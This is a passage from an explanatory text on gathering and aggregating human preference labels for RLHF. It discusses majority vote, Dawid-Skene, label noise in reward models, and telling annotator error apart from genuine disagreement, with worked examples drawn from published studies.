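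## Combining judgements and measuring noise

Even well-paid workers with plenty of time make mistakes. A requester can ask several people about the same item and combine their answers into one label, which is called aggregation. Crowd work researchers studied at length how best to do this, but RLHF projects have tended to collect one judgement for each comparison and rely on the reward model to average out the errors.

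### Majority vote

The simplest method is majority vote, which gives each item the label that most workers chose. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, worked out how much it helps. If every worker is right with probability p and the workers make their mistakes independently, the majority of an odd number of workers, n, is right with probability

q = Σ C(n, i) × p^(n − i) × (1 − p)^i, summed over i from 0 to (n − 1)/2

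where i is the number of workers who are wrong.

| Accuracy of each worker | Three workers | Five workers | Nine workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% |

If workers are right less than half the time, majority voting makes the labels worse. If three workers are each right 40% of the time, their majority vote is right only about 35% of the time.

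Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested how many Mechanical Turk workers it takes to match an expert in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*. They had ten workers label every item in five language tasks, and paid $25.82 for 21,690 labels. In one task, workers read 100 news headlines and rated each from 0 to 100 for six emotions, such as anger and fear. One worker's ratings correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.42 on average, compared with 0.58 for another expert. Averaging four workers' ratings matched one expert overall. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but surprise took nine, and even ten did not match an expert on fear.

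For tasks with a right answer, Snow and colleagues combined workers' answers by majority vote. When ten workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, the majority was right 89.7% of the time, slightly below the 91% to 96% agreement among experts. When workers chose the meaning of "president" in 177 passages, the majority differed from the expert label only once, by nine votes to one, and that label was an error.

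These results made crowd work look like good value for money, but voting removes only the mistakes that workers make independently. It doesn't remove biases they share, such as those in Eickhoff's experiment.

### Giving better workers more weight

Majority vote counts every worker equally. Suppose one worker is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. A majority vote of the three is right 79% of the time, so the requester would do better to ask only the first worker.

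A better method is to weight each vote by the worker's accuracy. Suppose the 90% worker prefers answer B, the two 60% workers prefer answer A, and the two answers were equally likely to be better before anyone voted. If B is better, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If A is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that B is better is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, even though A got more votes.

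This amounts to giving each worker a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.20 for the 90% worker and 0.41 for each of the others. Outvoting her would take six 60% workers. Someone who answers at random has a weight of zero.

Snow and colleagues estimated each worker's reliability from items that experts had already labelled. Weighting the votes by these estimates raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the sentence task, and by 3.4 points on a task where workers judged which of two events happened first.

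### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

A requester without expert labels can still estimate how accurate the workers are. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do this for medical records, where several people may record the same fact about a patient and nobody knows the true answer. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* applies the same model to anaesthetists' ratings of patients' health. The algorithm works as follows:

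1. Take a majority vote on every item.
2. Treat the results as correct, and count how often each worker gave each answer to items with each label. These counts give an estimate of the worker's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how probable each label is for every item, as in the example above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the estimates stop changing.

From the second round, an item that is 80% likely to be B counts as four-fifths of a B and one-fifth of an A. The calculation in step 3 is

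P(label k) ∝ P(k) × Π π_w(k, answer of w), multiplied over all workers w who judged the item

where P(k) is how common label k is overall, and π_w(k, answer) is the probability that worker w gives that answer when the true label is k.

Suppose the algorithm starts without the three workers' accuracies, which are 90%, 60% and 60%. The first round estimates each worker's accuracy by how often they match the majority, which is 82% of pairs for the best worker and 76% for each of the others. These estimates are too close together because each worker's own vote helped to form the majority. But the two weaker workers agree with each other on only 52% of pairs, while each agrees with the best worker on 58%. With enough pairs, further rounds of the procedure, which Dawid and Skene described as "slow but sure", use this difference to bring the estimates close to 90% and 60%.

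The algorithm estimates a separate error rate for each label, which helps when workers err in one direction. A cautious worker might mark 95% of harmful chatbot answers as harmful, but also 30% of harmless ones. Her "harmful" label then raises the odds that an answer is harmful about threefold (0.95 / 0.30), while her "harmless" label raises the odds that it is harmless fourteenfold (0.70 / 0.05). In a preference comparison, the labels A and B are only positions on the screen, so a single accuracy for each worker is usually enough.

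*A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) describes many later versions of the original algorithm. One of them, GLAD, also estimates how difficult each item is, so a mistake on a hard item lowers a worker's estimated ability less. Others group similar workers, because the original algorithm is unreliable when each person has labelled only a few items.

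Dawid-Skene can improve only slightly on majority vote. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, trained models to recognise objects in photos, using labels from about nine workers per photo. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.433 with majority vote, 0.447 with Dawid-Skene and 0.512 with the correct labels. The algorithm also assumes that workers make mistakes independently. If most workers simply pick the longer answer, it will rate them as accurate and give little weight to the few who read carefully.

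### One judgement per comparison

None of these methods work if only one person judges each item. With a single label per item, every worker agrees perfectly with the "majority", and Dawid-Skene rates them all as perfect. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI found that, on summary comparisons that several workers had judged, taking the most common answer from three workers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected one label per comparison so that they could label as many comparisons as possible.

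The improvement was smaller than the formula for majority vote predicts. If each worker were right 72% of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority of three would be right 81% of the time, a gain of nine points instead of five.

One reason is that the researchers made mistakes too. They agreed with one another 73% of the time. If each of them was right with probability r and their mistakes were independent, then r² + (1 − r)² = 0.73, so r is about 0.84. Even a perfect label would then match a researcher only 84% of the time. Workers who match the researchers 72% of the time would be about 82% accurate. The majority of three workers would be right 92% of the time but match a researcher only 78% of the time, which is close to the observed 77%. However, the 73% has a margin of error of four points and comes from a different set of comparisons.

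Differences in difficulty would also reduce the gain from voting. Suppose workers are right 94% of the time on half the pairs and can only guess on the rest, for an average of 72%. Voting raises accuracy on the easy half to almost 100% but does nothing for the other half, so the average rises only to 74.5%. Workers may also have used the same shortcuts, and some of the apparent mistakes may have been real differences of opinion. The published figures fit several combinations of these explanations.

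### More pairs or more votes

A developer who can pay for 30,000 judgements can label 30,000 pairs once or 10,000 pairs three times. As a rough rule, N labels with accuracy a are worth about N × (2a − 1)² perfect ones, because random mistakes weaken the pattern the model has to learn. A random guess is worth nothing, and a label with 72% accuracy is worth about 0.19 of a perfect one.

By this rule, the majority vote in the summary project, with its 77% agreement, was worth 0.29 of a perfect label. That is one and a half times as much as a single judgement, for three times as much work. (Random mistakes by the researchers lower both values in the same proportion, so they do not affect the comparison.) OpenAI was therefore probably right to collect single labels, as long as new pairs were cheap. Three votes would have been better value only if producing a pair had cost at least about three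 times as much as judging it once. This might happen if experts had to write the prompts, but a language model can produce two summaries of an existing Reddit post for very little.

Khetan and colleagues argued for single labels in general and found a way to estimate workers' accuracy without any repeated labels. They first train a model on all the labels, then compare each worker's labels with the model's predictions. A worker who answers at random will disagree with the model more often than a careful one. They then train the model again, giving less weight to labels from unreliable workers. Two rounds were enough in their experiments. The method requires a record of who supplied each label, and many labels from each worker.

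They also proved a limit on how much the remaining errors can hurt the model. For a fixed number of labels, the limit is proportional to

√r / (1 − 2β)

where r is the number of labels per item, and β is the average probability that the method still gives to the wrong answer. For workers with 90% accuracy, this is 1.6 with one label per item and 1.9 with three, so single labels are better. For workers with 72% accuracy, it is 5.2 with one and 4.0 with three, so repeated labels are better. The two are equal at an accuracy of about 82.5%, almost exactly the estimate for OpenAI's workers after allowing for the researchers' mistakes.

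This limit describes the worst case. In the experiments, labelling each image once worked best even when workers were much less accurate. In one test with ten kinds of image, only a fifth of the simulated workers knew the answers and the rest guessed, but single labels still gave the best model. Single labels also worked best for the photos, which real workers had labelled.

Sheng and colleagues found that getting repeated labels for the same examples was sometimes better than labelling new ones. They added random errors to the labels in 12 existing datasets and trained decision trees, a simple kind of model. When labels were 60% accurate and the model already had 100 examples of mushrooms to classify, getting more labels for those examples helped more than labelling new ones. When labels were 80% accurate and the model had only 50 examples, labelling new ones helped more. New examples are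 most useful while a model is still learning quickly from each one, and cleaner labels may help more once progress slows.

Repeated labels also do better when items are expensive to prepare. If preparing an item costs three times as much as labelling it once, collecting five labels instead of one only doubles the total cost per item, from four times the price of a label to eight. With these costs and labels that were 60% accurate, five labels per item beat one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

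Sheng and colleagues got the best results by collecting extra labels only for items where both the existing labels and the model's predictions left the answer uncertain. When workers were 60% accurate, this gave models an average accuracy of 79.5%, compared with 73.7% when the extra labels were spread evenly. Choosing the items with the most evenly divided votes worked badly, because most of the extra labels went to a small set of items and none went to items where the first few votes happened to agree on the wrong answer. When three workers with 60% accuracy all agree, they are still wrong 23% of the time.

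Both papers mainly used simulated mistakes, and Sheng and colleagues warned that real workers' mistakes are likely to be correlated, which would make repeated labels less useful than these experiments suggest. The case for repeated labels is stronger when a developer is testing a reward model. If the test labels are 80% accurate, even a perfect reward model will score only 80%. Three independent votes per pair would raise both figures to about 90%, and a test set is usually small enough to make the extra votes affordable.

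### How noise shrinks the scores

Random mistakes in the training data can make preferences look weaker than they are. Suppose 90% of people would choose answer A over answer B, but workers record the opposite of their real preference on 20% of comparisons. The share of labels favouring A is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between the two scores is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share favouring A, so it falls from 2.20 to 1.05. More data will not correct this, because the reward model is accurately learning labels that include the mistakes.

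| Share who really prefer A | Share of labels for A | True difference in scores | Learned difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56.0% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 68.0% | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 74.0% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

The order of the answers stays the same, but the largest differences shrink the most. The learned difference cannot exceed ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, however much better A is. A reward model trained on these labels will therefore have trouble distinguishing a slightly worse answer from a terrible one.

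This carries over to the chatbot. If the original model writes A and B equally often and the penalty strength is 1, the ideally trained chatbot writes A as often as the labels favour it, which is 74% of the time instead of 90%. A developer could bring the share back to 90% by reducing the penalty strength to about 0.48. But a lower penalty also magnifies any bias that workers share, because random answers do not shrink a shared preference for long answers in the way that they shrink real preferences.

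A 20% error rate is not extreme. A worker who is careful on 60% of comparisons and chooses at random on the rest will record the opposite of her preference on about 20% of all comparisons. Liu and colleagues cite several sources that report noise above 20% in many preference datasets. They also cite experiments by Yang Gao and colleagues in which noisier preferences led to worse models for summarising and dialogue.

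### Training with noisy labels

If the developer knows the error rate, e, the reward model can allow for it. Instead of predicting that a worker will choose A with probability σ(r_A − r_B), it predicts

P(worker chooses A) = e + (1 − 2e) × σ(r_A − r_B)

With e = 0.2, a pair where 74% of labels favour A now gets a difference of 2.20, as it should. The correction is risky if the developer overestimates e. If workers in fact make no mistakes and 74% of people prefer A, the reward model will learn a difference of 2.20, about twice the correct value. If 85% prefer A, no difference is large enough to fit the data, because the formula allows at most 80%. Khetan and colleagues describe a related correction that becomes unstable when labels are close to random.

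Label smoothing is a more cautious approach. The developer trains the reward model as though each choice were, say, only 90% certain, so no single mistake can have too much influence. But this shrinks the scores further. In the example above, it would reduce the target from 74% to 69% and the difference from 1.05 to 0.81. Liu and colleagues list smoothing among the existing remedies, along with filtering out suspect labels and making the training formula less sensitive to mistakes. They argue that developers can do only a limited amount once the labels have arrived.

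Close pairs and careless workers produce similar data, which is a problem for all these corrections. A 74% share for A could mean that workers made mistakes or that about a quarter of them preferred B. The developer needs other evidence to tell which, such as repeated questions or pairs with a known answer.

### Leaving out weaker workers

Stiennon and colleagues found that removing the least reliable workers to reduce noise did not help their reward model. Their attempts to filter the data generally made the model less accurate.

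The rule for valuing labels suggests why. Suppose half the labels come from workers who are 77% accurate and half from workers who are 69% accurate. The average accuracy is 73%, so 10,000 labels are worth about 2,100 perfect ones. The 5,000 labels from the more accurate workers would be worth only about 1,460. Dropping the weaker workers raises average accuracy but loses nearly a third of the total value, because workers who are right 69% of the time still supply useful information.

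Filtering works better when some people make very little effort. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) studies the pairs of responses that chatbots such as ChatGPT sometimes show users to compare. Users know what they wanted from their question, but they have no reason to choose carefully. The company cannot plant gold questions or ask users the same thing twice to check their choices.

Cai and Li proposed producing the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while those who click at random will choose each model about half the time. The probability that a user chooses the stronger model's answer is

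1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

where η is how often the user pays attention, and μ is how often an attentive user would choose the stronger model. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user will choose it about 37 times in 50, and one who pays attention a fifth of the time about 27 times. An algorithm of the same family as Dawid-Skene then estimates η for every user.

The method needs a separate estimate of μ, the probability that an attentive annotator chooses the stronger model. Someone who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive if μ is 0.6, or attentive only a fifth of the time and guessing otherwise if μ is 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen pairs.

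The researchers tested the method on 400 simulated users, each of whom made 50 comparisons. A reward model made the attentive choices and a random number generator made the others. The researchers trained a language model directly on these choices, without first training a separate reward model, and measured how often it beat the original model. Keeping only the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised this win rate by one to six percentage points in four tests. Stricter filtering eventually made the results worse because too little data remained. When both answers in a comparison came from the same model, the method could not identify careless users and filtering made no difference.

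In two of the tests, a fifth of the simulated users paid attention only 20% of the time, and the rest 98% of the time. By the same rule as before, 10,000 labels from this group are equivalent to about 6,800 perfect ones, and removing the careless fifth raises that to about 7,700. OpenAI had already trained its workers and dismissed the worst, so it probably had few careless workers left to remove.

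Real users are also more complicated than the simulated ones. Someone might read every answer but prefer the weaker model's shorter replies. Cai and Li's algorithm would wrongly classify this person as inattentive, and the developer would discard their choices.

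## Telling error from real disagreement

Methods such as Dawid-Skene assume that every item has one right answer, so they treat a worker whom the others regularly outvote as inaccurate. That worker may be careless, but may also want different things from a chatbot than the others do. A requester who guesses wrong will either train the model on mistakes or discard a minority's views.

### Four reasons for the same choice

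Suppose a user asks whether to take away the car keys of her elderly mother, who has become forgetful. Answer A suggests a driving assessment, while Answer B advises taking the keys tonight. Most workers choose A, but four choose B.

The first of the four clicked without reading. The second assumed that the mother had already had an accident, which the user never mentioned. The third took "better" to mean "more definite". The fourth understood the question and the instruction as everyone else did, but cares more about other road users than about the mother's independence.

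A dissenting vote looks the same in the data whether it was caused by carelessness, an ambiguous item, a different reading of the criterion or different values. The requester should discard careless votes, add the missing detail to ambiguous items, define "better" if annotators read it differently, and keep votes that reflect different values.

### CrowdTruth

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued that disagreement is often information about the item. They asked crowdworkers to read sentences from medical texts, each with two highlighted terms, and to pick the relation between the terms from a list that included "treats", "causes" and "symptom". Workers could pick more than one relation, "none" or "other". The researchers did not take a majority vote. Their method, which they called crowd truth, gave every relation a score:

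score(k) = n_k / √(n_1² + n_2² + …)

Here n_k is the number of workers who picked relation k. A relation's score is 1 if every worker picks only that relation. For one sentence, four workers picked "causes", three "associated with" and four "other", which gives scores of 0.62, 0.47 and 0.62. A sentence's highest score measures how clear it is, and the researchers gave unclear sentences less weight in training and testing.

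Some of the disagreement came from ambiguous sentences. One said that when antibiotics were in short supply, people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. A reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't say so. In other cases the categories overlapped. For a drug that can bring on a disease, for example, workers split between "causes" and "side effect".

The method also looks for careless workers by comparing each worker's picks with everyone else's, after leaving out the least clear sentences. Someone who often disagrees with the crowd counts as a poor worker only if she also generally disagrees with every other individual worker. Aroyo and Welty reported that these measures were more than 90% effective at finding poor workers. The second condition protects workers in a minority as long as the crowd includes a few of them, but it also protects workers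 who take the same shortcut.

This takes many labels. The pattern of answers stabilized only with about 15 to 20 workers per sentence, whereas RLHF projects often collect one judgement per comparison.

Aroyo and Welty also objected to detailed guidelines, which they thought raised agreement without raising quality. One set of official guidelines required annotators to treat locations as fixed, so they had to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in the capital in a sentence about her leaving it. Guidelines can clearly have this effect, but they can also clear up real confusion, as they seem to have done for the Peking University team. Agreement rises in both cases, so a rise alone isn't enough to tell which has happened.

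On average, the crowd was right 81% of the time and medical experts 79%. The crowd's lead came entirely from the vague relation "associated with", where it scored 87% and the experts 31%. Across the other eleven relations, the experts averaged 84% and the crowd 80%. The experts' characteristic mistake was to mark relations they knew to be true but the sentence did not express.

Aroyo and Welty's evidence doesn't support their claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". They measured accuracy and described the experts' mistakes, and neither makes sense unless some answers are wrong.

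### Communities with different answers

Snow and colleagues' results had encouraged researchers to assume that Mechanical Turk workers could stand in for anyone. *Turkers, Scholars, “Arafat” and “Peace”* (Sen, Giesel and colleagues, 2015) tested this by asking 39 workers and 72 scholars to rate from 0 to 4 how closely pairs of terms were related. On everyday terms, the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.91, close to the 0.94 expected within one group. But the groups disagreed on some pairs, such as "Arafat" and "peace", which workers rated 0.33 on average and scholars rated 2.38.

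People disagreed more about specialist terms from history, biology and psychology. Ratings by workers and by experts in the relevant field had a correlation of 0.76, compared with about 0.89 within a group. Workers rated 18% of these pairs as completely unrelated, and experts only 4%.

Everyone also rated five pairs twice, which helps to separate error from disagreement. On specialist terms, workers' two ratings differed by an average of 0.54 points and experts' by 0.26, so workers were less sure of their answers. But ratings from two different workers differed by 1.06 points, about twice as much as two ratings from the same worker. Inconsistency therefore explains only part of the disagreement, although people may have remembered their first answers, which would make them seem more consistent than they were.

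Sen and colleagues then tested software that estimates how related two terms are. On the psychology pairs, the most sophisticated program's estimates correlated at 0.67 with workers' ratings but only 0.22 with psychologists' ratings, even after training on the psychologists' ratings. A developer who tested the program only against ratings from Mechanical Turk would have badly overestimated how well it served psychologists.

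These groups differed mainly in what they knew, rather than in what they wanted. A psychologist sees connections that other people miss. The equivalent for a chatbot would be workers who prefer an answer that a specialist would find shallow.

### Modelling each worker

If people disagree systematically, a developer can train a model to predict each person's answer and decide later how to combine the predictions. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes a single model that predicts the answers of all the workers in a dataset. One reason to predict individual answers is that majority votes can contradict each other. If three people label one insult and a different three label a similar one, the first may count as hate speech and the second not, even if every person is consistent. On seven subjective tasks, the model did at least as well as standard ones, and its uncertainty matched workers'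 disagreement more closely.

A model needs many labels from one person to learn that person's habits. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that grouping workers who tend to agree and training one model per group gives better results and takes less computing.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose whose predicted answers count. The paper deals with detecting toxic comments, and cites an estimate that over a third of annotators disagree with a typical "toxic" label even after allowing for noise. The developer specifies a jury, for example six men and six women divided evenly among four ethnic groups. The software picks matching people from the dataset, predicts how each would rate the comment, and combines the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up to measure how much the verdict depends on the individuals picked. It can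 also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict.

The predictions of individuals' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone. Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset's implicit jury. The moderators' juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments.

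The 14% figure shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new verdicts were better. The 31.5 figure also suggests that the dataset contained few non-binary people, so a few individuals may represent a large and varied group. Someone still has to choose the jury, but the method makes that choice visible, whereas in a majority vote the jury is whoever happened to take the job.

These ideas have been slow to change ordinary practice. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on data annotation from 2020 to 2025 and argue that the field still relies on an idea of "ground truth" in which disagreement is technical noise.

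### What one score loses

RLHF normally gives each answer a single score for everyone. Suppose 60% of workers choose answer A over answer B. At least three different situations could produce this split:

| Situation | Choose A | Two people agree | One person repeats her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans slightly towards A | 60% | 52% | 52% |
| 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B | 60% | 52% | 100% |
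| 20% firmly prefer A and the rest guess | 60% | 52% | 60% |

The Bradley-Terry model gives A the same lead in all three cases, ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. The agreement rate and kappa are also the same, so distinguishing the cases requires asking the same person the same question again.

The difference matters after training. If the original model writes both answers equally often and the penalty strength is 0.1, the ideally trained chatbot will write A 98% of the time. This is fine in the first and third situations, where nobody firmly prefers B. In the second, 40% of users almost never get the answer they want, although the chatbot could have satisfied everyone by asking which kind of answer they preferred.

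A single score can also depend on which other answers are in the data. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If workers compare every pair 100 times, A wins 120 comparisons, B wins 140 and C wins 40. The reward model will put B first, because with equal numbers of comparisons the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their total wins. Without C in the data, it would put A first, even though nobody's opinion of A and B has changed.

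*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proposes a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores, to account for "hidden context", which is anything that influences people's choices but doesn't appear in the data. In the example, A would get a wide range because some people put it first and others last, and B would get a narrower one. A cautious developer could then avoid answers that a large minority strongly dislikes. But careless choices can also widen the range, and as Gordon and colleagues point out, a developer who knows that 40% disagree still doesn't know who they are or why they disagree.

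### Preference data that keeps the disagreement

To study this, researchers need to know who made each choice. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes ratings of chatbot answers by 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries, including samples that match the census in Britain and the United States. Before rating any answers, the crowdworkers completed a survey about their background and what they wanted from a chatbot, and the dataset links every rating to the person's profile under a pseudonym. The project sought out controversial subjects and gave people no guidelines on what made an answer good.

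This design suits a project that wants people's own views. It also makes different values harder to distinguish from different readings of the criterion, because each person decided what to rate. The census samples represent two rich countries much better than they represent the world, though they are still a large improvement on InstructGPT's small team.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) lists reasons people disagree about particular answers, based on a reading of 100 comparisons with conflicting choices from each of two datasets. Some requests didn't specify what the user needed, so each answer suited a different kind of user. In other comparisons, people differed in taste or disagreed about format, whether the chatbot should refuse, or which of two refusals was better.

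Individual workers also often disagreed about how long an answer should be, so a reward model that corrects for their average preference would still be wrong for many of them. The researchers had selected comparisons with conflicting choices and judged the causes themselves, so their list shows what can cause disagreement but not how common each cause is.

Establishing whose values a finished dataset contains is harder. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) sorted 6,501 examples from Anthropic's data by the human value they reflected. Seeking information accounted for 37% and knowledge for 31%, while justice and rights accounted for only 3%. But the study included rejected answers as well as chosen ones, so the figures mainly reflect what people talked to the chatbot about, which may not show what they value.

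Buyl and colleagues instead checked workers' choices against written principles. When two principles favour different answers, the choice shows which one the worker puts first. The researchers call a choice arbitrary when it goes against the principles without such a conflict, and they found that this happened frequently in both Anthropic's and the Peking University data. An arbitrary choice could be a mistake or reflect a value missing from the list.

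### Answers without an opinion behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no preferences to disagree about, contrary to what the work so far assumes. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart gave nearly random answers on several issues. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion, and researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

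Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which depend on cues such as question order. They recommend discarding non-attitudes, improving the question when preferences are constructed, and improving the task when confusion causes mistakes. In their view, only genuine preferences are ready for methods that represent diverse opinions.

They looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They called a pair of similar prompts inconsistent if the same person's ratings of the two differed by at least 15 points. For the median participant, 56.4% of pairs were inconsistent in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

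They also looked closely at 44 cases from PRISM in which a person gave different ratings to an identical answer to the same prompt. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as task errors and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West was a good role model as 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

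PluriHarms examined three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. Ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other.

They also found that less consistent people rated prompts an average of 13 points less harmful. Dropping these people reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Age, politics and other traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a requester could not screen for it in advance.

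### How well the evidence holds up

The 56.4% overstates how often people contradicted themselves. The table that reports it lists only 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM, or 19.9%. A later check found that 54.9% of pairs were inconsistent in a pool of 43,933, so the median probably comes from that larger pool. More importantly, the researchers matched only the prompts, not the chatbot's answers. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. In the rest, people may have rated a better answer higher, as the project wanted.

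PluriHarms has a similar problem. By its own breakdown, more than half of its 240 inconsistent pairs apparently involved prompts that the researchers thought *should* get different ratings. The 16.7% rate for equivalent prompts is better evidence, though it comes from only three pairs. The rate was 5% for a harmless pair about executives at Goldman Sachs and 24% for the reactor pair, which many people would not know how to judge.

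The researchers classified 44 cases that they had already selected for inconsistency, and they acknowledge that the classification cannot show how common non-attitudes are. It is also partly circular, because they decided whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about each exchange and called the inconsistency a non-attitude if not. They classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes for that reason.

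The link between inconsistency and the reversed verdicts is the weakest. Here the researchers measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, relative to that person's overall variation, instead of repeating prompts. Suppose one worker rates five privacy requests between 90 and 100, while another rates them anywhere from 5 to 80 depending on the request. The second worker will tend to look less consistent, but may be drawing finer distinctions. Dropping such people could remove a more permissive view of harm, which is a disagreement about values.

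The filter was also drastic, since it removed the less consistent half of the group. In simulated panels of five people, keeping only the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, while keeping only the less consistent half reversed it on 11. Some of the reversals therefore come from dropping half the group, regardless of which half.

RLHF usually relies on choices between two answers, which may be steadier than ratings. A worker could rate two answers 70 and 55 on Monday and both 20 points lower on Friday, but she would choose the same answer on both days. No one trained a model on the filtered data, so the effect on a chatbot is unknown. Ghafouri and colleagues call this an open question.

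They also anticipate the objection that better statistical models of noise could account for the inconsistency. They accept that such models exist, but reply that an answer with no opinion behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on wording. This is persuasive, because modelling cannot recover an opinion that a person does not have. Another objection is that errors average out in large datasets, and they reply that errors in a consistent direction do not. That is true in general, but their main evidence that the errors have a consistent direction is the doubtful measure of variation within themes.

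Another objection is that people were inconsistent because they weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and varies with wording and subject. The first point is weak because Gadiraju and colleagues found that careless workers often pass such checks. The second is better, although people may also pay less attention to dull or technical prompts.

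They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are across RLHF data. They argue that human feedback remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, though some people expect it to matter less as training methods change. Their general warning stands even if their percentages are too high. Before deciding how to represent a disagreement, a developer should check that the people involved would give the same answers again.

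### A procedure for finding the cause

A requester can look for the cause of a disagreement by repeating items, rewording them and talking to workers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each worker's items, at least 20 items apart, with a minimum of 15–20 repeats per worker. At the 5% rate, a job of 10,000 judgements shared among five workers would need 500 repeats, or 100 per worker. At 50 cents a judgement, this would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. A hundred repeats per worker are enough to tell a careful person from a guesser even when the paired answers are close, while the suggested minimum is enough only when the difference is obvious.

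Next, the requester rewords some items without changing their meaning and shows both versions to the same people on different days. If people's choices change with the wording, they are probably constructing their preferences as they answer. The requester can then add a missing detail or define the criterion, and see whether workers who disagreed now agree. Because this changes the meaning of the question, the results should be counted separately.

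Neither test finds every cause. A worker who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will pass the repeats and may pass the rewording. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend interviewing 10 to 20 workers about how they understood the criteria. *From Noise to Nuance* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 101 papers on subjective labelling, also recommends asking workers for their reasons and for the experiences and values behind them. People sometimes invent reasons afterwards, so the requester should check the stated reasons against the workers' choices.

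| Cause | Repeated items | Reworded items | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Choices change even on obvious pairs | Choices change without a pattern | Worker cannot describe the answers |
| Ambiguous item | Many workers change their choice on the same item | Agreement rises when the missing detail is added | Workers imagined different situations |
| Different readings of the criterion | Choices stay the same | Agreement rises when the criterion is defined | Workers define "better" differently |
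| Different values | Choices stay the same | Disagreement remains | Workers describe the same trade-off but weigh it differently |
| No settled opinion | Choices change on some subjects only | Choices follow the wording | Worker says she has no strong view |

In the car keys example, repeated items would probably expose the worker who clicked without reading. Specifying whether the mother had had an accident would settle the second worker's choice, and defining "better" would settle the third's. The fourth would still choose B and could explain why. The requester should keep that vote and record who cast it, as PRISM did, so that the developer can decide openly how much weight to give it.

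## Sharing the judging with models and users

Developers can repeat questions and interview workers only if they know who is judging and can ask them again. They now also collect feedback by having language models label comparisons and people correct the labels, by letting users rate answers while they chat, and by having professionals write criteria for a model to apply. They still have to find out how good the judge is in each case.

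### Models label and people check

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million to train reward models. People first checked a small set of pairs. They had to use a search engine to verify facts and a language model to run code, but they made the final choice themselves. Language models then labelled more pairs, with similar pairs that people had labelled as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the language models' labels, tested it on the people's labels, and looked for more pairs like those it got wrong. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. Software then filtered the remaining millions without further human work.

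To find out what the people contributed, the researchers ran the first round in several ways.

| What people used to check the pairs | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| Starting point, before any new checking | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| The same, plus notes by a language model on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and language models | 74.2 |

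The scores are averages over several benchmarks, which are sets of comparisons with known answers. They measure how well the trained reward model performed, not how many labels were correct. In a related test, having language models filter the pairs on their own raised the score by only 0.1 points.

Neither people nor models alone added much. The same people labelled a different set of pairs for each of the last three rows, and reward models trained on those sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. The gain of 0.4 could therefore be due to chance, but the gain of 3.2 is too large for that. The full procedure allowed both search engines and language models, so the experiment does not show which of them helped.

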